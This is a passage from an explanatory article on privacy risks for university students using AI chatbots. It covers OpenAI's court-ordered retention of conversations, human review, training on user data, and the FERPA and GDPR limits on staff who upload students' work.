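The API column matters because students may not know which company is behind a tutor on their course website. OpenAI argued that the order made little sense for the API, since users there can't pick out individual conversations to delete, but the court kept the API in the order. A university can avoid sending text to a company by running a model on its own computer. Caccavale and colleagues did this for the mock-audit chatbot at the Technical University of Denmark, running a small, freely downloadable model on a single graphics card. They later sent students the transcripts. A university that stores conversations locally still has to protect them, and a model this small can't do everything that ChatGPT can.

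### Storage, human review and training

Anyone with access to a stored conversation, such as a lawyer, an administrator or someone who breaks into the system, can read exactly what the student wrote. Students can limit this by deleting conversations or by using a Temporary Chat, which stays out of the chat history and which OpenAI does not use to improve its models. But the 2025 order showed that a court can suspend deletion without asking users.

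Staff or contractors may also read conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has established this. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in another privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms stating that the company may disclose prompts to third parties. Even if that defence succeeds, it won't show that users read or understood the terms.

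Training creates a different risk, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and deleting an old one doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

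The Times's lawsuit involves this risk too, because the newspaper submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI says that the news organisations' paid experts had to manipulate the chatbot to get such results. It cites a filing in a related case, brought by the Center for Investigative Reporting, that includes a prompt threatening to murder a kitten. The Times acknowledged that its examples don't reflect how an average person uses ChatGPT. Models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, as popular news articles do. A student's essay that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced, so the storage of their conversations is probably the greater risk for most students. The order increased only the storage risk, because OpenAI could use the saved copies only to meet its legal obligations.

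### When staff upload students' work

Students can decide what to type into their own accounts, but they may not know that a lecturer has put their essay into a chatbot, an AI marker or a detector. The law treats a lecturer's use of a student's essay differently from the student's own use.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars universities that receive federal education funding from disclosing identifiable information from a student's records without written consent. A marked essay that the university keeps under the student's name is usually such a record. The university may share it with a company without consent if the company does work that staff would otherwise do, remains under the university's direct control in how it handles the records, and uses them only for that work. A contract can set these conditions, but a lecturer's personal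 ChatGPT account normally has no such contract, so pasting in a named essay may well break the rule. Removing everything that could identify the student generally avoids the problem.

FERPA restricts universities, not students, so it doesn't protect a student who pastes her own essay into a free chatbot. Zhou, Kilhoffer and colleagues (2024), in *The teachers are confused as well*, cite research finding that FERPA also governs newer educational technology poorly. They report that states have tried to fill the gaps with 128 laws, so protection varies by state.

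The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled in the *Nowak* case that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A university that sends them to an AI company needs a legal basis, must tell students, and may send only what the purpose requires. If the company acts on the university's behalf, the two need a contract. Further conditions apply when the data leaves Europe. Work labeled with a student number instead of a name is still personal data, because the university can tell whose it is.

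The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An AI system that set a final degree mark, or a detector score that led directly to a penalty, could fall under this rule. Approval by a staff member helps only if that person really considers the result and can change it.

At the University of Reading, some markers pasted suspicious exam answers into online AI detectors. They may have been sending students' work to companies that had no agreement with the university, and could easily have broken Britain's version of the GDPR.

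### What students disclose, and whether they worry

The evidence on students themselves is much thinner than the court record. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about language models in computing education: 12 students, four professors and four people working in industry. Participants' concerns included "privacy leakage", wrong answers, bias and cheating. However, privacy leakage was one of five topics the interviewer had prepared, and the interviewer asked directly whether people had worried about it or experienced it. The interviews therefore don't show that participants would have brought it up themselves.

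The sample can't show how common such experiences are either. Even if none of the 12 students had ever had private information leaked, the true rate among similar students could be as high as about 22%. The researchers recruited people through Twitter and personal contacts, and some participants had adapted language models themselves, so the group probably knew more about data handling than most students. Students also usually wouldn't find out if a stranger had read their conversations.

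Zhou and colleagues interviewed everyone separately to protect students' privacy, because their use of AI might have broken university rules. For some students, the fact that they used AI at all may be more sensitive than anything they wrote to it.

Zhou and colleagues summarise a larger survey, in which Shaengchart and colleagues asked 400 students in Thailand about ChatGPT and found that privacy and security had no significant relationship with students' acceptance of it for education. Zhou and colleagues suggest that students may be unaware of the risks, but note that it is unclear how the survey asked about privacy. Students could also know the risks and accept them, or they could all be about equally worried, in which case differences in concern could not explain who accepts ChatGPT. With 400 students, the survey would probably have detected a correlation of 0.15 or more, so a strong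 link is unlikely if the questions measured privacy concern properly.

The student representatives at California State University reported that some students avoided the university's version of ChatGPT for fear of monitoring. If so, that fear led them to accounts where OpenAI trains on conversations by default and, in summer 2025, had to keep the conversations they deleted. The representatives were relaying what they had heard from their peers and gave no count.

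There is little evidence about how many students discuss personal or emotional matters, such as their health, their family or a failed exam, with a chatbot. OpenAI told the court that users share their "most private thoughts, feelings, and concerns" and engage more openly when they know they can delete a conversation. Both claims are plausible, but the company was arguing against the order and offered no measurements. As examples of what people disclose, it cited press articles about using ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and gift ideas.

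OpenAI's records could have provided a test. News of the order reached users in June 2025, and university accounts were exempt. If students had become more guarded because of it, personal details should have become rarer in consumer accounts relative to university ones:

effect of the order = change in consumer accounts − change in university accounts

The comparison would need students of similar age and background in both groups, and software to count the disclosures so that researchers wouldn't have to read them. It would also miss anyone who had never heard of the order.

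Finding out whether students know their settings is easier. Researchers could ask students whether OpenAI trains on their conversations, then have them check the settings page. If 60% believed it didn't but only 25% had training switched off, at least 35% of students would be wrong. A survey that measures only how worried students are can't distinguish a student who has made an informed choice from one who has never seen the setting.

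Studies that measure actual harm are even rarer, although privacy was the second most common ethical concern in the largest recent review. Neither the interviews nor the Thai survey measured harm. The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, so researchers could ask European universities how many of their documented breaches involved a chatbot, an AI marker or a detector, what those breaches exposed, and what happened to the students afterwards. The answers would miss breaches that nobody noticed and anything that happened in students' personal accounts, but they would give a minimum count.
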